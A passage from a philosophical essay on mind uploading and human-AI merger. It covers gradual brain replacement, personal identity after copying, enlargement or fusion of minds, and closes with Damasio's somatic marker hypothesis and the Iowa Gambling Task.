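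Wiley and Koene accept treating a mind as a type. They compare it to a book, which remains one book however many copies the printer makes. The comparison doesn't fit Jake as well. Burning one copy of a novel does no harm to the novel, but Jake, on the moon, is afraid of dying. He wants to know what will happen to this particular copy, so it doesn't help him that the type will survive.

David Lewis kept ordinary logic by holding, as Weir explains it, that when someone splits in two, there were two people all along, who shared everything up to the split. On this view, the number of people in the scanner depends on what the technicians do later. Parfit instead argued that identity isn't what matters in survival.

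Schneider's argument defeats simple patternism as a theory of numerical identity. But patternism with a rule against branching is consistent, so the argument does not show that a scan that destroys the original is fatal. A patternist who adds this rule has to accept that it looks arbitrary.

Copies can also be out of date, which matters because Ray Kurzweil hopes backups will remove most causes of death. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who stores a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup five months old. She has lost five months and needs to retake her knitting course. The loss would be much worse if the backup were ten years old, and a lot like death if it dated from when she was five. Schwitzgebel concludes that for such beings "death" and "same person"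 would be matters of degree.

### One per cent a month

Chalmers offers the best-known argument that gradual replacement preserves the person. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, so that after 100 months his brain is entirely silicon. Call him Dave₁ after one month, Dave₂ after two, and so on.

1. At every step, Dave is the same person as he was a month earlier.
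2. If he is the same person at every step, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

Premise 2 is just the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Premise 1 is plausible because replacing 1 per cent of a brain seems too small a change to end anyone's existence. People who disagree can make the steps smaller, down to single neurons, but to keep rejecting the premise they would have to say that swapping one neuron could kill a person, even though people lose neurons all the time.

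The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Someone could therefore say that Dave dies gradually, with nearly all of him surviving each of the hundred steps but little or nothing surviving them all. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone.

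He also argues that if Dave stays awake, swapping a few neurons won't interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next. Dave's consciousness will therefore be a single continuous stream through the whole process, and where there is a single stream, the original person survives.

Weir responds to the first argument with a counterexample. He thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits do the work of the tissue they replace. But that difference helps his argument only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

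Weir is right that the small size of each step proves nothing by itself, so the argument has to rest on preserved function. But the Lego patient would get worse month by month, and everyone would know why he died, while Dave never shows a symptom. Anyone who thinks Dave has died must therefore explain what killed him. Someone who believes that living brain tissue is essential can give an explanation, but it will only restate that belief.

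Weir takes his reply to the argument from experience from Joseph Corabi and Schneider. The reply is that there might be experience at every moment, with no gap, even though the experience is Dave's at the start and someone else's by the end. If "continuous" is defined to rule this out, nobody has shown that Dave's consciousness is continuous. Corabi and Schneider also dismiss Chalmers's prediction that friends and family would come to accept gradual replacement as survival, because they would accept an undetectable replica too.

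Chalmers presents an opposing argument alongside his own. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's body unharmed, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading is death. In the other argument, surgeons speed up the gradual procedure from months to hours, minutes and then seconds, and there seems to be no speed at which Dave stops surviving. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which suggests that Dave would survive destructive uploading too.

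These conclusions can't both be true. Chalmers says he is unsure whether people would survive instant uploading, though he leans towards thinking they would. He is "reasonably confident" that they would survive gradual uploading. His argument covers only circuits that behave exactly like the tissue they replace, not the more capable ones that a merger would need.

### Whether speed or distance matters

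Wiley and Koene think it is a mistake to trust gradual replacement more than copying. They imagine a scan-and-copy procedure that produces the same artificial brain, atom for atom, as gradual replacement would. They also describe an intermediate procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which billions of artificial neurons settle next to the biological ones, learn their functions, and all take over at once.

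Instantaneous replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. Even inside the head, an artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the one it replaces. Its centre lies some 10 to 100 microns away, so each neuron's function makes a small jump. Over a whole brain, these jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why, if those jumps do no harm, a move of a few metres across an operating theatre should.

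Slow replacement differs from instantaneous replacement only in speed, and it is still fast. To finish in 100 days, surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. Dave's 100 months would still require more than 300 a second. Wiley and Koene find no rate at which survival would turn into death, and no reason to think survival depends on the rate. They conclude that either all the procedures preserve the person or none does. They would like to count them all as survival, but their argument is equally consistent with all of them being fatal.

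Wiley and Koene distinguish this from the heap puzzle it resembles. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, so there must be a change somewhere in between, but people dispute whether gradual replacement differs from copying.

These arguments are weak insofar as they rely on the end product being identical. Numerical identity can depend on how a thing came about, not only on what it is like. A forgery that matched a painting atom for atom would still be a forgery. Chalmers suggests that a pessimist about copying should say something similar about the ship of Theseus. A ship whose crew replaces its planks one at a time seems to remain the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Identity would then depend on each new part working alongside the old ones before they are removed. Gradual replacement meets this condition at almost any speed and scan-and-copy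 does not, while instantaneous replacement is hard to classify.

Wiley and Koene make a good case against the view that slowness itself helps a person survive brain replacement. But they have not ruled out that it matters whether the new brain grows out of the old one.

### Whether anyone is conscious at the end

An artificial brain could behave exactly like Dave's and feel nothing. Schneider warns in Nautilus that if chips can't support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would end the patient's life as a conscious being. The result would be what philosophers call a "zombie", which acts like the earlier self but has no experience. This warning doesn't depend on any theory of identity. But even a conscious upload might be someone else, so consciousness doesn't guarantee survival.

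Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Biological theorists, such as John Searle and Ned Block, think it depends on biology. No instrument could settle the matter. A simple argument for functionalism is that swapping one neuron for an equivalent chip makes a negligible difference to consciousness, so swapping all of them must leave it intact. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) lays out this argument as a challenge to rival theories, but the argument is open to the Lego objection.

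Chalmers has a better version, the fading-qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). He asks what would happen to Dave's experience along the way if the finished silicon brain were not conscious. There are two possibilities:

- His experience might vanish all at once. Then some tiny replacement, perhaps of a single neuron, takes him from a full conscious life to nothing. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
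- It might fade. Then at some stage Dave sees only in black and white, say, or has lost his hearing but not his sight. His circuits do exactly what his neurons would have done, so he goes on praising the sunset and insists that nothing has changed. He is conscious, thinks clearly, and is completely wrong about his own experience.

Since neither is easy to believe, Chalmers concludes that Dave's experience would stay as it was.

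People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke sincerely insist that they can see. But they bump into furniture, and their mistake comes from brain damage, whereas nothing in Dave is malfunctioning. A biological theorist can consistently answer that Dave's reports are no evidence either way, because his circuits were built to produce the same reports whatever he feels. But then a person could lose nearly all experience without being able to notice, which is a lot to accept without independent evidence that neurons are special. Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness, or how silicon could.

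Biological theorists can also question whether the equivalent chip is possible. Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, does this with an idea from Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston. An ordinary program is "immortal", in the sense that it can move to a new machine when the old one breaks. A mortal computation is so closely fitted to its hardware that it ends when the hardware does. Wang thinks that consciousness is of the mortal kind, and points to three features:

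- Mortal computation needs a constant flow of energy. The brain's energy use drops markedly in deep anaesthesia and coma.
- Its settings develop in one piece of hardware and work only there. In a similar way, every experience belongs to a particular subject.
- It wears out, and consciousness too weakens with degenerative disease and ends with death.

Wang concludes that an upload without these features isn't conscious, so there is no point in continuing as one. In his view, an upload that has them is conscious, but its consciousness is tied to its own hardware and belongs to "it", no longer to "me". He applies this to Dave's case too, arguing that a chip might match a neuron's electrical signals for a while, but a neuron also depends on its chemistry, its blood supply and the cells around it. Wang grants that a perfect substitute is conceivable but denies that the laws of nature allow one.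 When critics object that brains replace their own matter anyway, he answers that a living brain does so by maintaining itself, while in an upload engineers make the replacements from outside.

The claim about substitutes is more convincing, since Chalmers simply assumes that perfect ones exist. The three features give Wang's argument too little support. Computers use energy and wear out too, and the fact that unconscious brains use less energy doesn't show that only metabolism can support consciousness. The second feature would explain why a scan can't carry a person's consciousness to another machine. It is a weaker objection to gradual replacement, because the surviving tissue could help tune each new part over months, much as a brain adapts to an injury. Wang says that the changes eventually add up to a break, but gives no way to tell when.

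In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 experts gave a median estimate of 90 per cent for the chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. That figure is probably too high, because people who dismiss the idea may be less inclined to take part in such a survey. It also concerns only what is possible in principle, so it gives someone choosing a particular chip little assurance that the chip would support subjective experience.

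If the optimists are wrong, people could connect their brains to an AI but could not replace the parts that give them experience. Schneider told Horgan that consciousness might then be "a sort of design ceiling" on enhancing human intelligence. The AI's intelligence would not be limited in this way.

### What philosophers think

A 2020 survey asked philosophers whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is survival or death. Of the about 1,000 who answered, some 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, 27 per cent chose survival, and the rest gave another answer.

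The same survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, and the result was much closer, with 40 per cent choosing death and 35 per cent survival. Both procedures leave nothing of the original brain, so doubts about whether a digital mind would be conscious may explain part of the gap between the uploading and teletransporter results. Psychological accounts of identity were the most popular, at 44 per cent, against 19 per cent for biological accounts and 15 per cent for a further fact. Quite a few philosophers who favour a psychological account must therefore doubt that a person would survive uploading.

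In an earlier survey, from 2009, philosophers' views on whether people survive teletransportation varied with their theory of personal identity. Chalmers reports that 67 per cent of those who held a psychological view thought people survive, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view and 33 per cent of those who believed in a further fact. The brain-preservation practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues questioned thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but they disagreed about whether it would really bring anyone back.

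The 2020 question did not distinguish between replacing a brain slowly and copying it all at once. Some of the 54 per cent may have been thinking only of a scan, and might think that Dave survives his hundred months of gradual replacement.

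## Enlarging a mind or fusing it with another: how much change a person survives

Dave's silicon brain makes him no smarter, so a merger has to change him more. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely and become enhanced, nonbiological systems.

Even if artificial parts can carry a person's mind without ending her life, it is unclear how far that mind could grow, or how much of another mind it could absorb, before she stopped existing.

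### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a range of operations on himself. In the first case, surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and he wakes up with a few apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and a new liking for acting. In later cases, he has more of Garbo's features and fewer of his own. In the last case, scientists destroy his brain and body and build a replica of the thirty-year-old Garbo out of new matter.

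Parfit plainly survives the first operation but not the last. There might be a sharp line somewhere in between, where changing one more cell and one more trait would turn survival into death. That seems far too small a difference to decide whether someone lives. No experiment could find the line either, because what a patient believes when he wakes up doesn't prove who he is. Parfit instead prefers the view that in the middle of the range, the question "Will I survive?" has no answer.

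Parfit compares the question of whether a person survives to a question about a club. The members stop meeting, and years later some of them start a club with the same name and rules. Someone who knows who met, when, and under what rules knows everything there is to know, even if he can't say whether the two clubs are the same. Parfit calls such questions empty. He grants that questions about survival wouldn't be empty if people had souls, and that there could have been evidence for souls. For example, a Japanese woman might have remembered being a Bronze Age warrior and burying a bracelet, and archaeologists might have dug it up where she told them to. If most people could recall past lives in this way, he would take souls seriously.

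Bernard Williams found this hard to accept when pain is involved. If the patient in the middle of the range is going to wake up in agony, he wants to know whether he will feel it, and nobody can be only partly the one who is in pain. Parfit admits his view is very hard to believe here, but he thinks a hidden line between survival and death is even less believable. He seems right about that, unless there are souls. But his argument shows only that some operations would be borderline, and a particular merger might still be a clear case of survival or death.

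A line drawn by decree, say at half of the original cells, can't make one operation as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than identity. These are mental links between one time and another, whatever causes them. They come in degrees, so the kind of survival worth wanting does too.

Karpus and Strasser (2025) suggest in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* that continued existence itself comes in degrees. They imagine a faulty teleporter that turns an astrophysicist into someone who believes the Earth is flat. On their view, she might continue to exist to some extent, whereas Parfit would say that she kept some of what matters in survival.

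Parfit also calls a person today *strongly connected* to a person yesterday if the number of direct links between them is at least half the number that hold from day to day in nearly everyone's life. Strong connectedness can't be identity, because it can hold from each day to the next without holding over many years. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and was then strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on, but he has only a few memories of any day twenty years ago. He is still the same person he was then, so his psychological criterion requires only an unbroken chain of strong connections from day to day, with the right kind of cause and no branching.

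Such a chain can lead a very long way from where it began. Suppose a mind gains new features while losing, each day, 1 per cent of whatever remains of its original memories, aims and traits. After a year, the fraction of the originals that is left is:

0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 per cent

The mind never changed enough in a single day to come near the threshold, so by the psychological criterion it still belongs to the same person. But very little of what matters to Parfit connects the mind at the end of the year to the mind at the start. A merger could therefore be slow enough to preserve identity and still leave almost nothing of the person who began it.

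### Retention and share

Parfit's surgeons swap one set of features for another of about the same size, but an AI would mostly add to a mind. Take a person with 1,000 memories, aims and traits, of which 900 survive in a merged mind that has 1,000,000. (The numbers are invented, and real minds don't divide so neatly.) Two different fractions describe what happened to her:

- Retention, the part of her that survived, is 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90 per cent.
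- Share, the part of the new mind that comes from her, is 900 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.09 per cent.

The two can come apart in either direction, as some equally invented cases show.

| Case | Features before | Features kept | Features after | Retention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 99% | 99% |
| A severe brain injury | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Growing up | 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
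| The merger | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.09% |

According to psychological theories of identity, whether a person survives depends on how much of her psychology is retained. If people normally have about 1,000 psychological links from one day to the next, Parfit's threshold is 500, and the woman who merges passes it easily, even if the merger happens overnight. The criterion doesn't limit how much else the later mind may contain.

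But the threshold was meant for minds of human size, and it gives odd results for larger ones. The merged mind could lose 999,000 of its features the next night and still have twice as many links as it needed. If the threshold is instead half of what the larger mind contains, which is 500,000, the woman's 900 links fall far short and she did not survive the merger. Parfit had no reason to choose between these versions, because they give nearly the same results for ordinary people.

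The woman's share of the merged mind's features clearly matters to qualitative identity, because two things are alike only if neither has much that the other lacks, and the merged mind has 999,100 features that she never had. Her share also matters on Facal's proposal that a person must keep a stable structure of beliefs and intentions belonging to one agent, since 900 features among a million might be too few to hold such a structure together. Someone who thinks people are brains or animals wouldn't count features.

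Ray Kurzweil says he will survive merging because his pattern will continue. He also predicts, in a passage that Weir quotes, that the biological part of human intelligence will become "of increasingly little consequence". The two claims are consistent, since a pattern can be complete and still be a tiny part of something else. But the prediction should worry anyone who hopes to enjoy the result as herself. If the merged mind used one of its million features, chosen at random, every second, one of hers would come up about once every 18 minutes.

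A count of surviving features is only a rough guide if it gives a telephone number the same weight as love for a daughter. Minds don't work at random, and a small part can be an important one. The United States Constitution is a tiny fraction of American law, but the rest has to conform to it. If the woman's 900 surviving features included the aims that all the others served, her share would understate her place in the merged mind. If they were mostly memories of holidays and old telephone numbers, even 90 per cent retention would overstate how much of her survived.

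### Growing up

Almost every adult has been through a change that scores low on both measures. A forty-year-old woman remembers almost nothing of being three, wants none of the same things and knows far more. Most people would still say that she was that child, and that growing up was good for her. So neither low retention nor low share is enough to show that someone has died, at least when the change is slow.

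The comparison is encouraging for people who want to merge, but the two changes have different causes. A child makes sense of each new thing with the mind she already has, and becomes an adult through many years of this, whereas a merger could deliver beliefs and habits ready-made. On the strictest version of the psychological criterion that Parfit describes, continuity of character survives even radical change if the causes are normal ones such as ageing and experience, but not if unwanted changes come from "direct tampering with the brain". Wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thinks we need not choose between these versions, because an abnormal cause gives people something just as good. He compares it to an artificial eye, which may or may not provide real "seeing" but is just as useful and pleasant.

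The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with childhood in the title of a 2008 essay, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. By a posthuman he means a being with at least one general capacity, for healthy life, thought or emotion, far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He starts from what people already value. Most would like somewhat better health, a sharper mind and a deeper enjoyment of music, and he sees no reason why improvements should stop being valuable at the present human maximum. The best posthuman experiences may be ones that nobody can yet imagine. In his *Letter from Utopia*, a future self describes a life in which, as Weir quotes it, "every second is so good that it would blow your mind".

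Bostrom thinks a person could survive the change if it adds capacities without taking old ones away, happens gradually and by her own choice, and leaves her with her memories and many of her basic desires. These conditions protect what she already has. He comes closest to limiting how much of the resulting mind is new when he asks that the new capacities leave her room to use the old ones from time to time.

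Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010). He holds that experiences and ways of living that are valuable for one species may have no value for another. Someone who became posthuman might no longer care about friendship or raising children as humans do, and would have given them up for goods she had no reason to want when she made the choice. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar supports moderate improvements but warns that radical ones would threaten people's identities by weakening their connection to the past they remember.

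Agar's point about value would stand even if the person survived. Growing up seems to be a counterexample, since a six-year-old who lives for hide-and-seek sees little point in long conversations over dinner, yet few adults regret having grown up. Agar could answer that a child who never grew up would miss part of a good human life, while an adult who never became posthuman would not. That answer works only if the standards for a good life come from one's species, which Bostrom has no reason to accept. But the adult's satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems, because she judges growing up by values she acquired in the process, just as a posthuman who was delighted with her change would judge it by values the change had given her.

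### Weir's dilemma

Bostrom's letter is signed "Your Possible Future Self", and it appeals to the reader's wish to be there. Weir argues that this usual reason for wanting to become posthuman conflicts with the usual reason for thinking it possible. His argument comes to this:

1. People want to become posthuman so that they themselves will escape death and enjoy what comes after.
2. That makes sense only if their own survival matters.
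3. Survival matters in that way only if identity is a deep fact, beyond the continuity of body and mind.
4. People think they can become posthuman because they believe identity is nothing more than such continuity.

The first three steps require identity to be deep, but the fourth requires it to be shallow. Most of the replies target the third step, which comes from Parfit.

Ernest Sosa replies that Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. If someone who loves cubes discovers that cubes just are solids with six square faces, she should start caring about such solids rather than stop loving cubes. Likewise, people who learn that their survival is only a kind of psychological continuity should start to value that continuity. Weir answers that someone who values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness could reasonably stop valuing it after learning that it is ordinary violet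 quartz.

Which comparison fits depends on why people value their survival. The amethyst owner valued the stone for one reason, which was false. Most people who fear death didn't first work out a theory of the soul, and many who are sure there are no souls still fear it. So Sosa has the stronger argument about ordinary life, but his argument is weaker for copying, because it commits him to saying that making a second upload of someone is as bad for her as death.

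Mark Johnston avoids this by insisting that identity matters in normal cases, while allowing that people can reasonably extend their self-concern to both copies in a bizarre one. Weir objects that people who want to become posthuman have exactly such bizarre cases in mind. His objection is fair for multiple uploads, but a single mind that grows without branching is less bizarre. Johnston's defence might cover that mind until its growth reached the middle of something like Parfit's range.

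David Lewis held that if a mind later splits, two people were there all along. On his theory, wanting continuity was supposed to be the same as wanting to survive. Weir applies a counterexample of Parfit's to uploads. A company uploads someone to two computers and later destroys the second. The person who ends up on the second computer has died, yet someone continuous with the original is still running on the first. The original's desire for continuity has been satisfied, but she may not have survived, so wanting continuity is different from wanting to survive, as Lewis conceded.

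Another response is to accept that identity is deep. A soul could in principle survive any transformation, which is an advantage for anyone planning a radical change. But for the same reason, we could not tell which transformations a person had survived, and Weir rejects the argument from gradual replacement that might have helped.

The last reply is to give up on personal survival and value the continuity for its own sake. Bostrom suggests something like this when he writes that preserving personal identity "is not everything". In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli (2025) raises the related question of why "our" future couldn't include superintelligent AIs. Weir doubts that many people would find continuity without survival attractive, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. He adds that anyone who does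 value continuity should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible.

That last step goes too far. Parfit held that the value of a future self depends partly on what that self is like, not only on how closely it is connected to the present one. If hypnosis removed his laziness, his untidiness and his fear of flying, he would be less connected to the person who woke up, but he would welcome the change. Weir's advice also fails to distinguish losing features from gaining them. It gives the woman with 1,000 features a reason to mind losing 100 of them, but no reason to refuse the 999,100 new ones, provided that they don't alter the features she keeps.

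The dilemma does weaken the sales pitch for merging. Someone who believes she is only a pattern can't promise herself, in the full everyday sense, that she will be there to enjoy the future. She can say that somebody closely connected to her will be, though ordinary survival from one year to the next may never have involved more than that.

### When two minds become one

All of this assumes that the new features belong to nobody else. Parfit considered a case where they belonged to another person in *Personal Identity*, published thirteen years before his book. Two people fall unconscious, their bodies grow together, and one person wakes up.

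Memories are easier to combine than other parts of two minds. In a later example of Parfit's, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember lightning striking a church in Venice, though she has never been to Italy. He calls this a quasi-memory, an apparent memory of an experience that somebody really had. After a fusion, the resulting person could quasi-remember both earlier lives in full, without one set of memories replacing the other.

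Aims are harder to combine. Compatible aims can both survive. If one person wants to see Venice and the other wants to see Padua, the new person can visit both. To show what happens when aims conflict, Parfit, who hates red hair and always votes Labour, imagines fusing with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative. Opposed desires of equal strength cancel, so the result is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. If one desire is stronger, it survives in a weakened form.

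If opposing desires subtract like numbers when minds fuse, as Parfit's examples suggest, the stronger desire prevails. If a person's desire to preserve a forest has strength 1 and an AI's desire to clear it has strength 10, the merged mind wants to clear it with strength 9. Her concern for the forest survives only as a slight reluctance in a being that does the opposite of what she wanted. A merged mind might instead keep both desires and feel torn, as people with conflicting desires often do.

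Parfit thinks fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death. It would change some of a person's desires and traits, but "only the very self-satisfied" would call that dying. He also compares it to marriage. People could choose their partners carefully, and perhaps try a "trial fusion" first. The comparison makes fusion sound milder than it is, because a married couple can go on disagreeing about politics, and can divorce. Many people would also gladly lose a bad temper, but two people whose convictions cancelled out probably wouldn't consider that an improvement.

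Gillett objected that fusion is hard even to imagine. Parfit (1987) replied that he used such cases to bring out what people believe about themselves, not to analyse their concepts.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe how a merger might happen through an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the cortex that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. On the theory they favour, interpretations of what is going on compete within each area of the cortex, and signals from other areas influence which one wins. The winner spreads until most of the cortex represents the same thing, which gives a person a single focus of attention. If an exocortex followed the same rules and had enough connections to the brain, each could influence which interpretation wins in the other.

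The brain and the exocortex would first have to learn to interpret each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. Memories already move between areas of the brain without anyone noticing, so a person's mind might gradually move into the exocortex as her brain aged. Two people could then link their exocortices. Sotala and Valpola think a direct link between brains would probably leave one focus of attention, but linked exocortices might support several trains of thought that drew on one shared memory.

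The hardware is a long way off. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola guess that joining two minds would take at least millions of connections. The Davis speech implant has 256 electrodes. The proposal also assumes that the whole cortex runs on variations of a single method, which neuroscientists dispute. And a superintelligent AI may have nothing like a cortex, in which case it would need a way to translate between its own workings and the exocortex.

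Even willing partners could misjudge each other. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to promote communism and then find, on further study, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Sotala and Valpola expect minds to find partners most easily when their aims can be combined with little compromise. A mind devoted to Finland's economy could join one devoted to Sweden's without giving up much, but would hesitate to join one devoted to Uganda's.

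### Counting minds

To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, which is roughly the reverse of fusing two brains. If a researcher then flashes the word "key" to the left of where the patient is looking, only the right hemisphere receives it. Because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, the patient says he saw nothing, yet his left hand picks a key out of a pile of objects. Sotala and Valpola accept the standard interpretation that the operation leaves two conscious minds, and infer that connecting two brains would leave one.

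Later evidence makes the lesson less certain. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say whether a shape had appeared on either side of their vision and point to its location with either hand. They couldn't tell whether two shapes on opposite sides matched. Pinto's team concluded that perception had split but consciousness had not. The study had only two patients, and because they were tested years after surgery, their brains may have found other routes for the information. Still, outside the laboratory people with split brains mostly behave like one person, and neither "one mind" nor "two minds" fits everything they do. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that such patients may not have a whole number of minds.

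Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, come closest to the opposite case. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay signals from the senses. Susan Dominus reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't, and that the family discovered the connection when Tatiana tried to scrape ketchup off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. Their family says each twin can also see some of what the other sees.

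Nobody who meets the twins seems to doubt that they are two people. They have different tastes and tempers, and they quarrel. It seems that two people can share sensations without becoming one person, and that separate likes and dislikes do more than separate senses to keep them distinct. The evidence comes largely from relatives, doctors and journalists, not controlled experiments. The twins have also been connected since before birth, so we can't infer from them what would happen to two adults connected later.

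Together these cases suggest that how many minds there are can be an empty question in Parfit's sense. If someone joined an AI through a steadily widening connection, there might be a stage at which no fact settled whether she and it were one mind or two. Questions about what they shared and whether they wanted the same things would still have answers.

### Whether joining an AI is growth or fusion

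Whether a person survives the merger depends on what she joins. An AI that had no aims of its own, and only stored facts and carried out skills, would add to her mind much as an education does. Her 999,100 new features would be hers, at least if she absorbed them slowly enough to use them. This would be growth, and under the psychological criterion she would survive it however small a share of the mind her original features became.

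If the AI had aims before it met her, and would have gone on pursuing them without her, joining it is fusion. Her share of the merged mind then also matters to identity. She kept 90 per cent of her features, which looked like survival, but the AI also has a claim to be the merged mind. If all 999,100 of the other features were the AI's, it kept everything it had and makes up 99.91 per cent of the result. The woman and the AI can't both be numerically identical to the merged mind, because they weren't identical to each other. If identity goes to the closest match, the merged mind is the AI with some human memories added. The criterion that Parfit sketched in 1971 rules out identity whenever two separate persons are both continuous with a later one, so if the AI counts as a person, the merged mind is neither of them.

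On a psychological theory, a person has good reason to hope she would survive the growth of her own mind, but very little reason to hope she would survive fusion with something much larger. Even if she did not survive fusion, she might keep much of what Parfit thinks matters, depending on how many of her aims were compatible with the AI's.

Some mergers would fall between enlarging a mind and fusing it with another. An exocortex that started out blank and learned beside a person's brain for twenty years might develop aims, but they would have grown out of hers, and it would be natural to call them her own. Someone who wanted above all to survive would do better to grow an AI this way than to join a finished one. But she would have to wait for it to become superintelligent, while the merger that Musk and Altman describe is meant to keep people from falling behind an AI that somebody else has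 already built.

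## What emotion does in choosing and acting, and what happens without it

A person's aims matter to a merged mind only if something moves it to act on them, and in people, emotion seems to provide much of that motivation. The poorer-copy argument depends on the idea that a merger could remove emotion and leave the intellect working as before. Neurologists have seen patients close to that condition, and many could no longer manage their own lives.

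### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The best-known of these patients is a man the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. Surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobe. Afterwards, as Silicon Canals retells the case, he scored in the superior range on tests of intellect but could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to file one document. He lost his job and entered business partnerships that other people would have refused. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes how Elliot listed many sensible ways to handle a social problem, then added that he still wouldn't know what to do. Elliot also said that subjects that once stirred strong feelings in him no longer did.

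*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes other patients like him, all with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Their memory, language, logic and attention were normal, and they still knew the rules of social life. But they chose friends badly, struggled to plan a working day and lost money. They also showed little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio found nothing else wrong that would explain their decisions, so he suspected that the loss of emotion was the cause.

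His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). It works like this:

1. Someone makes a choice, and it turns out well or badly. The outcome brings an emotion, which includes changes in the body such as a racing heart or a tight stomach.
2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. When a similar situation comes up, she recalls the facts, and the link brings back the bodily state. Either her body really changes (the "body loop"), or her brain imitates the signals her body would have sent (the "as if" loop).
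4. The bodily state marks the option she is considering as good or bad. She may notice a gut feeling, or the marker may bias her without her noticing.
5. She drops the options with bad markers and reasons about the rest.

On this account, emotion reduces the number of options a person has to reason about. Suppose a woman has 20 job offers, each with 10 possible outcomes, for a total of 200 combinations. If markers rule out 17 of the offers, only 30 combinations are left. Damasio expects that without markers, the options would look nearly equal, and she would either plod through all of them, as Elliot did with his filing, or pick on impulse. If Damasio is right, a merger that removed a person's emotions would also remove part of their ability to decide, which the AI would have to replace.

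### The card game

Damasio's group tested the hypothesis with a game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Each player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins the player money, and some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties | Result after ten cards |
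|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | frequent, smaller | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| B | $100 | rare, very large | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| C | $50 | frequent, small | $500 − $250 = +$250 |
| D | $50 | rare, larger | $500 − $250 = +$250 |

The group compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried every deck, gradually moved towards C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway. The patients kept preferring A and B until they had lost the whole loan and needed to borrow more.

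The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients never developed this response, although they reacted normally after losing money. It seems that losses still affected them but didn't give rise to a warning the next time.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew. Healthy players appeared to start choosing the good decks before they could say which ones were good, as if a bodily feeling had guided them before they knew anything.

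### What the players knew

That result may have come from the experimenters' broad, open questions, since people often leave out things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, ran the game with 40 students. Half got the original questions, and half got a detailed questionnaire that made them rate each deck and estimate what it paid. At every check, starting after 20 cards, most students in the questionnaire group could correctly identify one of the best decks. They did this more reliably in their answers than in their play. Unconscious feelings might still have helped them, but the results can be explained without any.

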